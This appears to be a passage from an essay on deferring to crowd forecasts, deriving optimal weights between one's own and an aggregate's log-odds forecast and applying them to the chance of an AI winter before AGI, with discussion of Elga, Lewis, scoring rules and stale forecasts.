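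(1 − w)²s² + w²c² + 2w(1 − w)rsc.

The variance is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

w = (s² − rsc) / (s² + c² − 2rsc).

Take a forecaster at 70% whose typical error is 1.5, and an illustrative crowd at 20% whose typical error is 1. An error of 1.5 either way would put the best forecast anywhere from 34% to 91%. For the crowd the range is 8% to 40%. If the correlation is 0.5, then

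w = (2.25 − 0.75) / (2.25 + 1 − 1.5) = 0.86.

The log-odds are 0.85 for the forecaster and −1.39 for the crowd. The weighted average is 0.14 × 0.85 − 0.86 × 1.39, or about −1.07, which is a probability of 26%.

| Weight on the crowd | Combined forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 54% | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 1.09 |
| 0.86 | 26% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.00 |

In the last column, giving the aggregate anywhere from half the weight to all of it keeps the error within about 11% of the minimum. A weight of 0.3, which people typically give advice, makes the error 25% larger than the minimum. Including the forecaster's own view improves on the crowd alone by only 2%, so most of the benefit comes from moving a long way towards the aggregate, not from choosing the exact weight.

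The assumed errors also imply that the gap between the two forecasts should typically be about 1.3 in log-odds. The actual gap is 2.2, which is large but not extraordinary. If the crowd were at 1%, the gap would be 5.4, about four times the typical size. The forecaster should then suspect that one side has made a mistake about the question or has much larger errors than assumed, and should find out which before averaging.

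### When your own view adds nothing

The weight on the crowd is 1 when r equals c/s, which is 0.67 in the example. The forecaster's error is then the crowd's error plus unrelated noise, so including the forecaster's view would only add that noise. Someone who formed their opinion by reading the same posts as the crowd, but less carefully, may be in this position.

At higher correlations the formula gives the crowd a weight above 1. With r = 0.8 it would move the forecast past the crowd's 20% to 13%, on the theory that the forecaster exaggerates the crowd's mistakes. Few people know their correlation with a crowd well enough to rely on that, so it is safer to stop at 20%.

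The philosophers' rules turn out to be special cases. For one peer with equally large errors, s = c and the weight is a half, whatever the correlation (unless it is perfect). Now suppose that the crowd consists of n people who are each as accurate as the forecaster, and that everyone's errors are equally correlated with everyone else's. Then the weight on their average is

w = n / (n + 1).

If you have 99 peers, your own view gets one hundredth of the weight. Elga discusses this exact number and admits that the result seems a little odd, but both he and Lewis accept it.

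To justify a larger share of the weight, a forecaster must therefore be more accurate than the typical member or make different mistakes. Making different mistakes is easier. Suppose that the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but only 0.1 with those of an outsider who is no more accurate than they are. The outsider should give their own forecast 31% of the weight, even if the aggregate includes thousands of people. A historian of computing who has never read an AI forecast might deserve that much weight against a site full of people who follow AI closely, but another person who reads the same newsletters as they do would not.

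### Thin crowds, different questions and old forecasts

The weight of 0.86 depends on the crowd being fairly good. The table gives the result for the same 70% and 20% under other assumptions.

| Situation | Own error | Crowd's error | Correlation | Weight on the crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 26% |
| Forecaster reasons independently of the crowd | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 33% |
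| Forecaster repeats the crowd's reasoning, with added noise | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 20% |
| Thin crowd | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 58% |
| Crowd answered a related question | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 50% |

The crowd in the last row is as good as in the first, but the difference between the questions adds a separate error of 1.5, which lowers the weight by more than half. Moving 86% of the way towards a forecast for a different question would give 26%, which rejects the forecaster's view much too confidently.

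Translating the crowd's forecast is better if the forecaster knows how the events are related. Suppose the 20% is for a halving of AI investment, and the forecaster wants the probability of a period that people call an AI winter. If they think people would call it that in 50% of cases with a halving and 5% of cases without one, the translated figure is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. Because the 50% and 5% are the forecaster's own estimates, the translated figure still deserves less weight than a direct crowd forecast would.

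Old forecasts need a different correction. Elga distinguishes an expert, whose probability you simply adopt, from a guru, whose judgement you trust but who lacks some of your information. If a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance but doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability they would have given had they known. A crowd that last answered in June 2026 has not seen the autumn's drop in AI shares. If you think that drop was twice as likely with a winter coming as without one, the crowd's 20% becomes 33%. Combining that with your own 70%, which already allows for the news, then gives 38% instead of 26%.

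The three error figures are guesses for the winter question, but a forecaster can estimate the weight from other questions. They could take thirty or more resolved questions on AI funding and revenue for which they recorded a forecast before seeing the crowd's, combine the two forecasts using weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and see which weight gives the lowest Brier score. The error changes so little near the best weight that thirty questions won't identify it precisely, but they may be enough to tell whether it is nearer 0.2 or 0.8.

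### Why some people should not defer

If everyone deferred, nobody would examine the evidence and the consensus would never improve, a free-riding problem that Lewis acknowledges. Suppose a hundred people announce estimates in turn, each mixing the average so far with their own independent evidence. If they all give the average so far half the weight, the final average is about as accurate as the average of 42 independent estimates. If they give it 90% of the weight, the final average is only about as accurate as the average of two or three independent estimates, because the first person's guess makes up 66% of it.

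Lewis's remedy is to publish one's independent impression and save the all-things-considered forecast for one's own decisions. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who pursues his own theories as a "worker ant" but says that if he became dictator he should carry out the consensus policy. Lewis worries that few people can devote years to an idea they think is probably wrong. Overconfident researchers may explore such ideas while more cautious people judge the results.

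Contests can encourage people to differ from the crowd, but they may do it by rewarding exaggeration. Suppose 100 people enter a contest with one question, about an event they all think has a 20% chance of happening. If 99 of them say 20%, the last can say 0% and win outright whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 80% of the time. Saying 0% gives a worse expected Brier score, 0.20 instead of 0.16, but a contest with a single prize rewards finishing first, which a good average score may not achieve. With more questions, the incentive to exaggerate is weaker but doesn't disappear.

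A better scheme pays people for how much they improve on the crowd. Suppose the crowd says k, a forecaster believes p and announces q. The amount by which they should expect to beat the crowd's Brier score is

(k − p)² − (q − p)².

People who copy the crowd's forecast earn nothing. They maximize their expected earnings by reporting the probability they believe, and can then expect (k − p)², the square of the gap between their probability and the crowd's. They can therefore expect to gain by reporting a real disagreement, but to lose if they invent one.

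But this rewards only the all-things-considered forecast. A forecaster who ends at 26% expects to score 0.004 better by announcing that than by repeating the crowd's 20%, and 0.19 worse by announcing the original 70%. An organiser who also wants independent impressions should collect them before revealing the crowd's forecast, then let people submit a second forecast, and score the two separately.

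### Writing the forecast down

The forecaster should first record their independent impression, with its date and main reasons, because it is hard to recall accurately after seeing the crowd's number. Next, they should check whether the crowd's question uses the same definitions as their own. If it doesn't, they translate the crowd's answer or give it less weight, and if the answer is old, they adjust it for the news since. They should then choose a weight before calculating the result, so that they aren't tempted to pick one that gives an answer they like.

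Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is in the middle of the range reached earlier from history, technology and investment. They run the private poll of thirty people described above, and it gives 20%. Their published forecast might then read as follows.

The independent impression is a 28% chance that an AI winter will begin before AGI exists. The crowd's forecast is 20%, from thirty people in six fields who privately answered the same question with the same wording. Giving the crowd's forecast a weight of 0.86 produces an all-things-considered forecast of 21%. The independent impression rises to about 49% if the four largest spenders announce lower combined capital expenditure for 2027, and falls to about 26% if they confirm an increase.

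The last two figures use the earlier estimates that such announcements would raise the chance of a winter by the end of 2028 from 10% to 36% or lower it to 7%, and they leave the chance of a later winter unchanged. The crowd's 20% would have to reflect the same news before the forecaster combined the numbers again.

The choice of weight hardly matters in this example because the two forecasts were already close. Any weight from a half to 1 gives between 20% and 24%. How far to defer matters much only to someone whose forecast is far from the aggregate, as that of the reader of 2020 might have been.

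### Was the reader of 2020 right to defer?

The reader who gave another winter a 70% chance claimed no special knowledge of AI's funding, and other people could study the same history. The reader's typical error was probably large, and a good crowd's would have been smaller, so they were right to say that they would defer to a better aggregate. If one had existed and its forecast had been 20%, the reader should probably have lowered theirs to below 40%.

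But they never had a better aggregate, and intending to defer to one doesn't justify moving towards a number nobody has produced. They could instead have followed another of Lewis's suggestions and imagined how a group of equally reasonable people would answer. Such people might easily have said anything from 10% to 70%, so the exercise would have moved the forecast some way below 70%, though not to any particular figure.

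Nothing since then has settled whether 70% was a good forecast. If the reader expected AGI in about 20 years, the 70% implied a winter hazard of 0.081 a year, and so a 62% chance of six years without a winter. The historical rate of 0.029 a year implied an 84% chance. The absence of a winter since 2020 is therefore about 1.4 times as likely under the historical rate, which is weak evidence against the reader's forecast.

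A reader who still held 70% in late 2026 would have better grounds for moving, because a large crowd now forecasts when AGI will arrive, though not when a winter will. With the historical winter hazard, 70% requires an AGI hazard of about 0.012 a year, or a median more than 50 years away. The October median on Metaculus was four years away. Suppose the reader doubles that to eight years to allow for the site's easier tests, then averages the logarithms of the two AGI hazards, giving the crowd's a weight of 0.86. This changes only the AGI hazard, which rises to 0.066, and the chance of a winter first falls from 70% to 31%.

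The reader did not make the same offer about their 1% forecast for an existential catastrophe before AGI, and that is harder to defend. With the same errors and a crowd forecast of 20%, they should have raised theirs to 14%. They may have had a good reason to trust themselves more on that question, such as a belief that many people overestimate dramatic dangers, but they would have needed to hold that belief before they knew whether the crowd's forecast was higher or lower than theirs.
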